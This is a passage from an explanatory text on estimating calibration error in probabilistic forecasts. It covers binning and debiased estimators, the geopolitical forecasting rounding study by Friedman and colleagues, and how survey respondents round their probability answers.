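Equal-mass bins avoid the nearly empty bins that caused most of the error with ResNet-110. For the same 200 simulated forecasts, 15 equal-mass bins have an expected squared error of about 0.0009, the square root of which is 3 percentage points instead of 7. The 13 least confident forecasts share one bin, and the other 14 bins hold forecasts close to 1, which add very little to the error.

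Roelofs and colleagues compared the two kinds of bins on simulated data modelled on ten image classifiers, this time with realistic miscalibration. Equal-mass bins had less bias throughout. The advantage was large for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and smaller for ImageNet, where confidences are less bunched.

Posocco and Bonnefoy got a less favourable result. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and two other types of model on synthetic data, and estimated their calibration errors from samples of 30 to 500 cases. For the confidence in the top answer, switching to equal-mass bins with no other change made the estimates worse. They suspect that the estimates vary more because the bin edges move with the sample. This extra variation would show up in their criterion, the relative error that 95% of estimates stay below, but not in an average bias. Above 300 cases, many of their estimators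 performed similarly.

The two studies also got different results for kernel smoothing, which replaces bins with a weighted average over nearby forecasts. One version was the best estimator for top-answer confidence in Posocco and Bonnefoy's tests, while another had by far the largest bias on the data modelled on image classifiers. An estimator's performance on one kind of confidence distribution is apparently a poor predictor of its performance on another.

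### Choosing a recalibration method with a biased estimate

This bias can distort comparisons between models because it is largest for the best calibrated ones and varies with how the confidences are distributed. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, a measured error of 12% on 200 cases could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution.

They then tested whether this affects a developer's choice of recalibration method. For each of the ten image classifiers, the options were histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). Choosing by the standard estimate, with 15 equal-width bins, gave the right method for three classifiers, while choosing at random would give 3.3 on average. Choosing by their own estimate, the monotonic sweep, gave the right method for seven. Both estimates led to the wrong method for both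 ImageNet classifiers.

The comparison covers only ten classifiers and somewhat favours the sweep. The "right" method was the one with the lowest error according to smooth, rising curves fitted to the data, and the sweep also assumes a rising curve. Still, the measure that was then standard only matched a random choice, which is a poor result.

Small samples limit all of these estimators. Roelofs and colleagues simulated evenly spread forecasts and allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a true calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 cases they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. They therefore doubt training methods that penalise a model for the calibration error measured on each batch of 128 examples.

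### Subtracting the expected chance error

Meteorologists had met this problem earlier, in the decomposition of the Brier score. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) showed that the standard decomposition gives biased estimates and proposed a correction. That paper and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* (Bröcker, 2012) are the sources of what machine-learning researchers now call the debiased estimator.

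It estimates the chance error in each bin and subtracts it. For a bin with m forecasts, mean forecast p̄ and observed frequency ȳ, the corrected squared gap is

(p̄ − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(m − 1)

Suppose 54 events happen in the bin with 100 forecasts at 0.5. The squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0025, so the result is −0.0009. A single bin cannot have a negative squared error, but over many samples the positive and negative results average to zero, which is the true value.

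The correction assumes that outcomes are independent. It is exact if all cases in the bin have the same true frequency, and otherwise subtracts slightly too much. It does not work for a bin with only one forecast. It removes only the chance error, so real errors that cancel inside a bin stay hidden, and an analyst still has to choose the bins with care. In the tests on image classifiers, the debiased estimator did better with equal-mass bins than with equal-width ones.

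### The monotonic sweep

The sweep uses the data to choose the number of bins. The analyst starts with two equal-mass bins, then tries three, four and so on, checking each time that the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. The first time it does fall, the analyst goes back to the previous number of bins and computes the ordinary binned error.

The assumption is that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so any measured fall must come from chance and shows that the bins have become too small. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption with a theoretical argument about models trained to maximise likelihood, as most classifiers are.

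The assumption can fail badly for other forecasters, such as the one in the previous section whose 62% events happened more often than the 78% ones. With two bins, the observed frequency falls from 0.78 in the lower bin to 0.62 in the upper bin, so the sweep goes back to a single bin and returns an error of zero.

On the data modelled on image classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than the debiased estimator's, mainly because the sweep did better on small samples. The debiased estimator was better on perfectly calibrated models. Four or fewer bins would be best for these models, but the sweep tends to pick more. Its result also can never be negative, so chance errors cannot average out.

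### Multiplying neighbouring errors

In September 2026, Chatterjee and Barber proposed an estimator without bins. The analyst sorts the n forecasts by stated probability and multiplies each forecast's error by that of the next one in the list:

rank-based estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Here pᵢ is the i-th smallest forecast and yᵢ its outcome, and the sum runs from 1 to n − 1. Neighbouring forecasts have almost the same stated probability, and so probably almost the same miscalibration, but their outcomes are independent. Suppose a model says 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.7. Each error yᵢ − pᵢ averages −0.2, and the product of two independent errors averages 0.04, which is the true squared miscalibration. For a calibrated model at 0.5, each error is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so the products are +0.25 and −0.25 equally often and average zero. But squaring the gap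 in a bin multiplies each error by itself as well as by the others, and those squares are never negative, so they can't cancel out.

On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared error, but it can fall short by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of forecasts and V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap between true frequency and stated probability. If the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, V is at most 2, so with 1,000 forecasts the shortfall is at most 0.003. V has no limit for the wildly oscillating curves used in the previous section's impossibility result.

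The rank-based estimate has low bias but is noisier than the debiased estimator with 15 bins. For a calibrated model with 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, Chatterjee and Barber's variance formula gives the rank-based estimate a standard deviation of about 0.006. The same kind of calculation gives about 0.001 for the debiased estimator. The difference arises because the rank-based estimate compares forecasts in pairs, and averaging over two forecasts removes less noise than averaging over a larger bin. With this sample, a model's root-mean-square error has to be around 10 percentage points before the estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero.

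Chatterjee and Barber compared their rank-based estimator with uncorrected binned ones on four language classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. They took reference values from a debiased estimate on 50,000 reviews. Overall, the rank-based estimates were much closer to the reference values than the binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but not consistently for the other two. Using one bin for every 20 reviews gave an error that stayed too high as the sample grew, as K/(6n) predicts when the ratio of bins to reviews is fixed. These results are averages over 100 samples at each size, so they show the low bias but hide much of the noise that a user with one sample would face.

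### Checking the direction of the error on held-out cases

The held-out estimator in *V-ECE* fits its recalibration function to four fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. For the ordinary ECE with two classes, only the direction of the recalibration matters. A held-out case contributes y − p if the function moves its forecast up, and p − y if the function moves it down.

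Suppose events with a forecast of 0.9 happen 75% of the time. A function fitted to the other cases will probably move 0.9 down, and the held-out cases then contribute 0.15 on average, which is the true gap. If the function wrongly moves the forecast up, they contribute −0.15. For a calibrated model, the function finds only chance patterns, which do not recur in the held-out cases, so the contributions average zero. The expected result is therefore never above the true ECE, however bad the recalibration function is. (In practice, the analyst replaces a negative total with zero, which pushes the average up a little.)

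Berta, Braun and colleagues, who proposed the method, tested it on 176 two-class classifiers. For each classifier, they drew new outcomes from a known calibration curve, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same cases for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions.

They were often too low instead. The default version recovered a median of 84% of the true ECE but only 37% of the true squared error, which depends on the size of the correction as well as its direction. For the ordinary ECE, 15 equal-mass bins were statistically as accurate as the default version. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases, so the old method may be adequate at that size if the analyst avoids equal-width bins.

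### Forecasters who repeat the same numbers

Most of this work is about classifiers whose outputs hardly ever repeat. Futami and Fujisawa explicitly assume this. A person who reports only multiples of ten percent uses at most eleven values, however many forecasts they make, so the cube-root rule does not apply.

The obvious way to bin such reports is to give each value its own bin. According to Stephenson and colleagues, early studies of weather forecasts did this, grouping forecasts by the issued probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on. This prevents real errors at different values from cancelling, but the chance error remains. A calibrated forecaster who makes 1,000 reports and uses all eleven values has an expected squared error of 0.00165, the square root of which is about 4 percentage points. The debiased estimator removes this expected error completely if every value in use occurs at least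 twice, so it is the natural choice for a scale with few values.

The sweep is harder to use when many reports are identical. If 300 of 1,000 reports are "50%", sorting them all into ten equal-mass bins of 100 splits those identical reports between bins. The frequencies in those bins then differ only by chance, and a chance drop from one bin to the next can stop the sweep early. An analyst could keep identical reports together, but the bins would no longer be equal in size.

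Chatterjee and Barber extend their estimator to tied reports. The analyst can put ties in random order, but then two analysts with the same data may get different answers. Chatterjee and Barber therefore also give a formula for the average over all possible orders, which uses every pair of identical reports. It multiplies errors from reports with different values only at the boundary between neighbouring values, such as 50% and 60%. The held-out estimator also works with ties, since the recalibration function can give every "50%" the same correction.

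### When the number of bins hardly matters

In some applications the choice of bins makes almost no difference. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) compared recalibration methods for models that label every pixel of an image, using street scenes, aerial photographs of roads and brain scans with tumours. Recomputing the ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins changed it only slightly for most methods and did not change their ranking.

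One reason is that every pixel counts as a forecast, so even with 50 bins, each bin contains many cases. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, though, so a million pixels provide much less information than a million independent forecasts. Another reason is that some of the differences were very large. On the street scenes, a single model had an ECE of 0.063 before recalibration, while a group of five models with averaged probabilities had an ECE of 0.011 after temperature scaling. Few plausible choices of bins would reverse that order. The study did not test fewer than 20 bins, which could hide more miscalibration.

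The same researchers also report a measure that gives every non-empty bin equal weight. Its value changed more with the number of bins, because a handful of pixels in a sparse bin count as much as the millions in a full one. The comparisons between methods still came out the same.

An estimate that is too high can also be good enough for ranking models. Berta, Braun and colleagues used each estimator to rank the eight models trained on each dataset by their ordinary two-class ECE, and the estimators that reused the same cases did better than the held-out ones. All eight models had the same test cases, so much of the inflation was probably common to all of them. If two models were tested on samples of different sizes, the one with fewer cases would look worse for that reason alone.

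## Rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts

Reporting on a coarse scale permanently discards the original forecasts, whereas binning them for evaluation does not. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much such scales reduce accuracy. They rounded numerical forecasts of world events to scales like those that US intelligence analysts use, and compared the Brier scores before and after.

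The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournaments. Questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues kept only the yes-or-no questions and the people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year, which left 1,832 forecasters, 380 questions and 888,328 forecasts. The project had randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and some to an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters", and most of them continued to outperform the others in later years.

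Many intelligence professionals doubted that small differences in probability meant anything in geopolitical forecasts. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asked what the difference was between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided exact numbers because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". If this worry about false precision is justified, rounding should do no harm, and it might even help by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

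The volunteers could enter any whole percentage, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the average forecaster used 22 different values in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two. The "unrounded" forecasts were therefore already somewhat coarse, and the study measures the accuracy lost by rounding them further.

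### Four coarse scales

Friedman and colleagues tried four scales:

- two equal categories, because phrases like "we assess" only tell the reader that something is more likely than not
- three equal categories, for low, moderate and high confidence
- seven equal categories, following the National Intelligence Council's list of probability words
- the seven unequal categories of the official lexicon that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015

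They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They randomly assigned each forecast on a boundary to the category above or below it.

All forecasts on a question share one outcome, so 888,328 forecasts provide far less evidence than forecasts of 888,328 independent events would. Friedman and colleagues therefore treated the question as the unit of analysis. For each question, they computed a group's average Brier score before and after rounding, and expressed the change as a percentage of the original score. An increase from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, would be a 25% loss. The table gives the mean loss over all questions, followed by the median.

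| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | 2015 lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 / 0.121 | 31.4% / 22.1% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.7% / 0.9% |
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 / 0.162 | 15.0% / 9.9% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.5% / 0.6% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 / 0.100 | 48.6% / 30.1% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 0.9% |
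| Superforecasters | 0.093 / 0.032 | 562.0% / 141.7% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 40.4% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 1.7% |

All but two of these losses are statistically significant. The exceptions are the 1.9% mean loss for all forecasters and the 0.2% median loss for untrained individuals, both with seven equal categories.

For most forecasters, two or three categories are clearly too few, but rounding to seven loses very little accuracy. The losses didn't depend on easy questions. They were similar for short and long time horizons, though the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed. A question's region and topic were weak predictors of the loss.

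### Why superforecasters lose most

Superforecasters have low Brier scores partly because they often give probabilities near 0% or 100% and are usually right. Rounding to equal-width categories makes these forecasts less accurate. With seven categories, the top one covers 85.7% to 100%, so a forecast of 99% is rounded to the midpoint, 92.9%. If the 99% forecast is calibrated, its expected Brier score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Rounding adds the squared difference between 0.99 and 0.929, about 0.0038, which raises the expected score by 38%.

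Rounding a calibrated 56% forecast to 50% adds almost as much to the expected score, 0.0036. But the expected score of a 56% forecast is already 0.246, so the loss is only 1.5%. Superforecasters' results show the same pattern across the scale. With seven equal categories, their mean loss was 1.8% in the middle category and 85.8% in the two outermost ones.

The largest percentages in the table, including the superforecasters' 562%, are averages of percentage increases, not increases in the average score. A few questions with tiny original scores can dominate such an average. If the superforecasters' average score of 0.093 had risen by 562%, it would have reached 0.62. That is impossible with two categories, because a forecast of 25% or 75% never scores worse than 0.5625.

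Suppose a forecaster gives one event a 3% chance and another 60%, and neither happens. Rounding the forecasts to 25% and 75% raises the first score from 0.0009 to 0.0625, a loss of 6,844%, and the second from 0.36 to 0.5625, a loss of 56%. The mean of these losses is 3,450%, but the average score rises by only 73%. The medians, which are much lower, better show what happened on a typical question.

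### The 2015 lexicon

Replacing seven equal categories with the 2015 lexicon's seven unequal ones reduced superforecasters' mean loss from 40.4% to 6.1%. The lexicon's highest category covers only 95% to 99%, though Friedman and colleagues also put forecasts of 100% in it. Rounding a calibrated 99% forecast to 97% raises its expected score by 4%, compared with 38% when it is rounded using equal categories.

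The narrow lowest, middle and highest categories cover about 20 percentage points in total, so the other four must be wide enough to cover the remaining 80. For calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a scale adds at least 0.0028 to the Brier score, compared with 0.0017 for seven equal categories. It did better than equal categories in the tournament because so many forecasts were near the ends, with 19% at exactly 0% or 100%.

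*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study, used 288 questions. Rounding made the score worse on 72% of them with the 2015 lexicon and on 68% with seven equal categories. So the lexicon did slight harm on more questions but avoided the largest losses.

### When rounding improves the score

Rounding improves a forecast's expected Brier score whenever it moves the forecast closer to the true frequency.

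If a forecaster's 95% forecasts come true only 80% of the time, the expected score of those forecasts is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.15² = 0.1825. Rounding them to 90% lowers the score to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1² = 0.17, an improvement of 7%. Rounding from 95% to 90% helps if the true frequency is below the midpoint, 92.5%, and hurts if it is above.

Ordinary forecasters in the tournament were overconfident enough that rounding some of their high forecasts down could improve their scores. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) notes that when the project's forecasters gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time. Rounding those forecasts to 92.9%, the top value on the scale of seven equal categories, should improve their score by about 3%.

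The results for the two outermost categories were mixed. Across all forecasters, rounding made the score 3.4% worse on average but improved it by 0.5% at the median. Friedman and colleagues also used the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Rounding the extreme forecasts improved this score by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every category under both scores.

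A median gain is weak evidence of overconfidence on its own. If a calibrated 90% forecast is rounded to 92.9%, its Brier score improves in the nine out of ten cases where the event happens, but its expected score gets worse by 0.0008. The median does not reflect how much worse the score gets in the tenth case. Here, the project's calibration record and the logarithmic scores make overconfidence the more likely explanation.

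Even a very coarse scale can improve the forecasts of people who are more overconfident than the tournament's volunteers. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials, mostly from NATO countries and their partners, on questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Replacing those 90% forecasts with 75%, the higher value on the two-category scale, would cut their expected Brier score from 0.354 to 0.278.

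But this benefit is accidental, and there are better ways to get it. Treating the officials' "90%" as 57% would lower the score further, to 0.245, without merging it with their "70%". Friedman also had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who did not read about it, and they could still use the whole scale.

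### The precision threshold

To find how many categories a scale needs before rounding stops doing detectable harm, Friedman and colleagues rounded each question's forecasts into an increasing number of equal categories. They defined the precision threshold as the smallest number of categories at which the median loss was no longer significantly greater than zero, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The threshold averaged 6.1 over 375 questions and was above seven on 42% of them.

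They then computed a threshold for each forecaster. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 categories. According to one of the study's regressions, an otherwise average man with no training and no team had a threshold of about three. Training was associated with an increase of 0.7 categories, and working in a team with an increase of 0.4. Forecasters with better Brier scores had higher thresholds, as did those who answered more questions.

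Education, numeracy and several tests of reasoning ability and thinking style did not significantly predict the threshold once the regression included the Brier score. Friedman and colleagues find this encouraging for agencies, because training staff is easier than replacing them. The share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten had no significant effect either, so writing 63% instead of 60% does not by itself indicate skill.

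The threshold depends heavily on the amount of data. Every digit is informative when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and their forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Rounding such forecasts to three equal categories raises the expected Brier score by 0.0093, but the change on a single forecast has a standard deviation of about 0.079, so an ordinary significance test needs around 200 independent forecasts to detect the loss half the time. With seven categories the loss is 0.0017, and the test needs around 1,100 forecasts. The number needed grows with the square of the number of categories.

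So a forecaster who has answered a couple of hundred questions can easily have a threshold of three without being limited to three levels of belief. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people who answered more questions had higher thresholds, and that how much of this was due to experience and how much to statistical power cannot be determined from the data.

### Midpoints and missing randomisation

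Rounding forecasts to a value other than their category's midpoint can preserve more accuracy. Suppose half of a superforecaster's forecasts in the top category are 96% and half are 100%, and both groups are calibrated. Rounding them all to the midpoint, 92.9%, raises their expected Brier score by 0.0030. Rounding them to their average, 98%, would raise it by only 0.0004, which is the loss from merging the two groups.

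Friedman and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average forecast in each category instead of the midpoint. According to the 2015 draft, this reduced the losses for most groups, but they remained statistically significant. Part of the loss in the main results therefore comes from using midpoints to represent the categories. Whether that part would arise in practice depends on which numbers readers attach to the categories.

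A more basic limitation is that everyone in the tournament gave percentages, so the study shows only what happens when an analyst rounds finished forecasts. People limited to seven options might think less hard about a question, or choose a different category from the one that rounding would give them.

Friedman and colleagues offer two defences. The first is that choosing a term from an official list already requires a rough idea of the probability, so the thinking should be similar. The second is that an experiment with words would be hard to score, because nobody knows whether an analyst's "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. But a tournament could give a random half of its forecasters a form with seven percentages to choose from, and their answers would be as easy to score as anyone else's.

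Friedman's survey of officials included a random comparison of numbers and words. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, so officials were still overconfident when they used words. But at the low end of the scale, statements given a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time, while those given 10% were true 32% of the time. The comparison is rough because a phrase covers a range of probabilities and the surveys used varying questions, but it suggests that people may not use words exactly as they would use rounded numbers.

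### Whether an undetected loss is zero

In an earlier test that Mellers and colleagues describe, rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 5% did not, and ordinary forecasters showed no significant loss even at 10%. These results do not establish that the second digit of an ordinary forecaster's prediction carries no information, or that superforecasters can distinguish only 20 levels of probability.

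Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that this misreads the statistics, because there is a small loss in each case that the test lacks the power to detect. Lewis points out that the measured losses grow steadily as the scale gets coarser and forecasters get more skilled, as one would expect if the losses from finer rounding and weaker forecasters were just too small to detect.

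The alternative also assumes, oddly, that people hold a fixed number of evenly spaced probabilities and gain new ones as they improve. Lewis thinks it far more plausible that everyone's estimates contain some error and that better forecasters' estimates contain less. In that case, there is no level of precision beyond which further digits are only noise. A superforecaster may be unable to distinguish 42% from 43% reliably, but the events they put at 43% may still happen slightly more often than those they put at 42%. Even someone who did think only in five-point steps might write 12% when undecided between 10% and 15%, and rounding would erase that information.

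Superforecasters often report probabilities between the multiples of five, which is further evidence that these finer distinctions carry information. If they were random, they would add needless error to the forecasts of the people who are best at avoiding it.

Rounding reliably improves accuracy for the forecaster whose 95% forecasts come true 80% of the time, so Lewis's claim that it should never do so is too strong. The claim holds for recalibrated forecasts, because merging categories cannot improve on the best score achievable when each category has its own value.

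Lewis proposes addressing the worry that "12%" sounds more certain than it is by stating how resilient the number is. A forecaster could write "12%, but I'd expect to move by 6 points if I spent another five hours on this". Rounding to 10% would not show how uncertain the forecaster is, and it would make the result of any later calculation that multiplies by the number a sixth smaller. Lewis grants that this much detail is overkill for telling a friend when you'll be back from town.

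### Rounding and noise in log-odds

Categories of equal width place 96% and 99.99999% close together, although the first allows for one failure in 25 and the second for one in ten million. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023) therefore proposes measuring precision in log-odds. On that scale, 51% and 55% are 0.04 and 0.20, while 96% and 99.99999% are 3.2 and 16.1.

Rounding log-odds to whole numbers allows the values 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%, 99.3% and so on, and their complements below 50%. A calibrated 99% becomes 99.3%, which raises its expected Brier score by only 0.1%. Rounding changes probabilities most near the middle of the scale, where a calibrated 62% becomes 50% and its expected Brier score rises by 6%. Log-odds rounding therefore suits forecasters who often have good reason to be nearly certain.

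niplav found that rounding worked poorly as a test of precision on small datasets, even in log-odds. The score zigzagged as the steps got larger, because rounding sometimes happened to move forecasts towards the outcome. Very coarse rounding also turned every forecast into 50%, which improved the score of anyone who did worse than chance.

niplav preferred to add random noise to the log-odds and widen its range until the average logarithmic score had dropped by 0.01. The smaller the range needed, the more precise the forecasts were supposed to be. It came to 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys, 1.28 for its prediction markets, 1.19 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 1.32 for another site, PredictionBook. (niplav calls these units bits, but the calculations use natural logarithms.) Noise with a range of 1.50 can move a 50% forecast anywhere between 32% and 68%.

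One reader of *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* proved that such noise always worsens the expected logarithmic score, so the score drops even if the forecasts contain no information. This score is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, and the difference between the two is the log-odds. Noise that is symmetric around zero leaves the average log-odds unchanged, so it lowers both scores by the same amount on average. The expected drop therefore doesn't depend on what happened, and shuffling all the outcomes would leave the measured precision the same.

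The method measures how close the forecasts are to 50%. For noise with a range of w, the expected drop is about p(1 − p)w²/24. A range of 1.19 implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.17, and a range of 1.50 implies about 0.11. Metaculus appeared more precise than the Good Judgment surveys because its forecasts were less extreme.

A more direct test is to compare forecasts within a category. Among forecasts that would round to 90%, an analyst can check whether events given a 92% chance happened more often than events given an 88% chance. If they did, the last digit carries information. But if there are equal numbers of each and the frequencies differ by less than two percentage points, rounding both to 90% still improves the Brier score, because the forecaster's four-point gap is more than twice the real difference. An agency that scores its analysts' raw numbers will then find that rounding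 helps, even though Lewis is right that the digit is worth keeping.

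## Survey respondents who round to tens, fives and fifty

Friedman and colleagues knew each forecast before they rounded it, but researchers who survey households receive answers that respondents have already rounded, and have to work out by how much. Much of the research on such rounding uses the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a survey of Americans aged 50 and over, held every two years since 1992. Since 2002, its interviewers have asked for the percent chance of events such as living to 75, leaving an inheritance or losing a job. Respondents can give any whole number from 0 to 100.

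In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) counted the answers to each question from 2002 to 2014. The table gives percentages for three of the questions.

| Answer | Living to 75 | Mutual funds rising in the next year | Paying over $8,000 in medical costs next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 7.9 |
| 0 or 100 | 20.4 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
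| Other multiples of ten | 39.0 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Other multiples of five | 5.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Any other number | 1.4 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| No answer | 3.8 | 15.7 | 0.9 |

About a quarter of the forecasts in the geopolitical tournaments were not multiples of five, compared with 1.4% of the answers about living to 75. (Language models also favour a few round numbers when asked for their confidence.)

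### Inferring a person's rounding habit

A respondent who says 30 may mean exactly 30, or may be rounding 26 or 34 to the nearest ten. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) used the person's other answers to judge which is more likely. If all of someone's answers to a group of questions are multiples of ten, and at least one is not 0, 50 or 100, Manski and Molinari assume the person rounds to the nearest ten and treat an answer of 30 as the interval from 25 to 35. If the same person had said 45 to another question, the assumed rounding would be to the nearest five, and the interval would be 27.5 to 32.5. Someone who only says 0, 50 or 100 could mean anything from 25 to 75 by "50".

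The method makes no assumption about where in the interval the person's belief lies, but it assumes that rounding habits carry over from one question to another. An interval that is too narrow may exclude what the person believes, which is worse than losing some information because the interval is too wide. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore require at least two answers as evidence that someone rounds finely. They also infer separate habits for the centre of the scale (25 to 75) and for the tails.

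Suppose someone answers four questions about personal finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85. The 2010 method would assume rounding to the nearest five everywhere, because two of the answers end in five. The newer method assumes that only in the tails, so 5 stands for a range of 2.5 to 7.5, but 30 stands for 25 to 35.

### Rounding habits from 2002 to 2014

*Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022), the published version of the study, reports that about half of respondents gave finer answers in the tails than in the centre, and only about 5% did the reverse. The share with finer tails was 61% for questions about personal finances, 45% for health and 40% for the general economy. Finer answers in the tails make sense if people care about ratios, since 5% is five times 1%, while 55% is only about 1.08 times 51%.

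Respondents also gave 25 and 75 much more often than other numbers ending in five. On the question about living to age 75, answers of 25 and 75 made up 8.2% of the total, while 35, 45, 55 and 65 together made up 1.0%. People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests tended to round less.

Respondents' rounding habits persist from one wave of interviews to the next, but less than the raw figures suggest. Giustinelli and colleagues, who describe the habits as quite stable, sorted respondents into seven categories by their least rounded answer to twelve repeated questions. Between 2010 and 2012, 44% of respondents stayed in the same category and another 38% moved to a neighbouring one. But most people were in one of two neighbouring categories to begin with, so about 32% would have stayed and 41% would have moved to a neighbouring category even if the 2010 and 2012 categories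 had been unrelated. The true persistence is probably higher than this comparison shows, because a single unusual answer can change someone's category.

### What respondents say about their rounding

*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), by the same three economists, reports the answers of 1,255 HRS respondents who were asked in 2016 for the percent chance that they would develop dementia. Interviewers asked those who gave a number whether it was exact or rounded. If it was rounded, they asked for an unrounded answer, which could be a range.

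About 35% of respondents said their first answer was exact, and 14% replaced a rounded number with a single unrounded one. Another 47% gave a range, either at this stage or earlier. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, twice the width the HRS method assigns to people who round to tens. One in ten ranges was at least 80 points wide. The follow-up question may have encouraged ranges, since it included examples such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

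Of the people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not include the number. In most of these cases, the number was more than five points outside the range. An interval centred on the first answer can therefore miss the range a person gives a minute later. Either the first answer was hasty or the person had no settled belief to report.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, asked households about their reasons for rounding in July 2024. Respondents had divided 100% between possible ranges of inflation, and 92% of them had used only multiples of five. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, report the main reason that 2,174 of them chose from a list:

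- 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations
- 24% wanted to simplify their answer
- 14% were uncertain about their answer
- 7% wanted to save time

When asked why they rounded, 14% of respondents cited uncertainty, and the rest chose other reasons, such as being unfamiliar with probability or inflation. Those who cited uncertainty spread their probabilities over inflation rates about as widely as everyone else. Rounding is therefore a poor sign that a particular person is uncertain, although across the whole sample, people who rounded more tended to report wider distributions.

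If the 41% meant their answer literally, treating their "30" as an interval is too generous, because they meant exactly 30. But they may have meant that they had no finer opinion to give. Having to make the probabilities add up to 100% probably also encouraged round numbers.

### Two meanings of fifty

An answer of 50 can mean that an event is as likely as not, or that the respondent has no idea. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, noticed that surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, contained suspiciously many 50s. The excess disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with the options written out instead of supplying their own number. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people had been using 50 for the phrase "fifty-fifty", to mean that they didn't know.

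This could badly distort a calibration test. Suppose a share u of the people who answer 50 have no idea, and that the event happens to them at the base rate b. For the others, the event really does have a 50% chance. The frequency among everyone who answered 50 is then

(1 − u) × 50% + u × b

Some survey respondents answer 50% when they have no idea how likely an event is. If half of a group does this and the other half correctly answers 10%, the average answer is 30%. An analyst who takes the answers at face value will find that people overestimate the risk by 20 points, although nobody in the group holds a mistaken belief. For an event with a base rate near 50%, the same habit would have almost no effect on measured calibration.

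The dementia answers give little support to the idea that 50 is unusually vague. Of the people who first said 50, 48% then gave a range, compared with 47% of the whole sample, and their ranges were about as wide as other people's. By contrast, 73% of the people who answered 0 called their answer exact.

Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, found more vagueness by checking answers in another American survey for inconsistencies. Interviewers asked for the lowest and highest amounts that $1,000 in a stock fund might be worth in a year, then for the chance that it would be worth more than certain thresholds. Someone who answers $950 and $1,150 should be almost sure that the investment will exceed $900, so if they put the chance at only 60%, that number can't be a precise belief. Even after allowing for people using "lowest possible" loosely, Gouret found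 that most answers of 50% were so heavily rounded that they only made sense as wide intervals. The same was true for questions about income and Social Security benefits.

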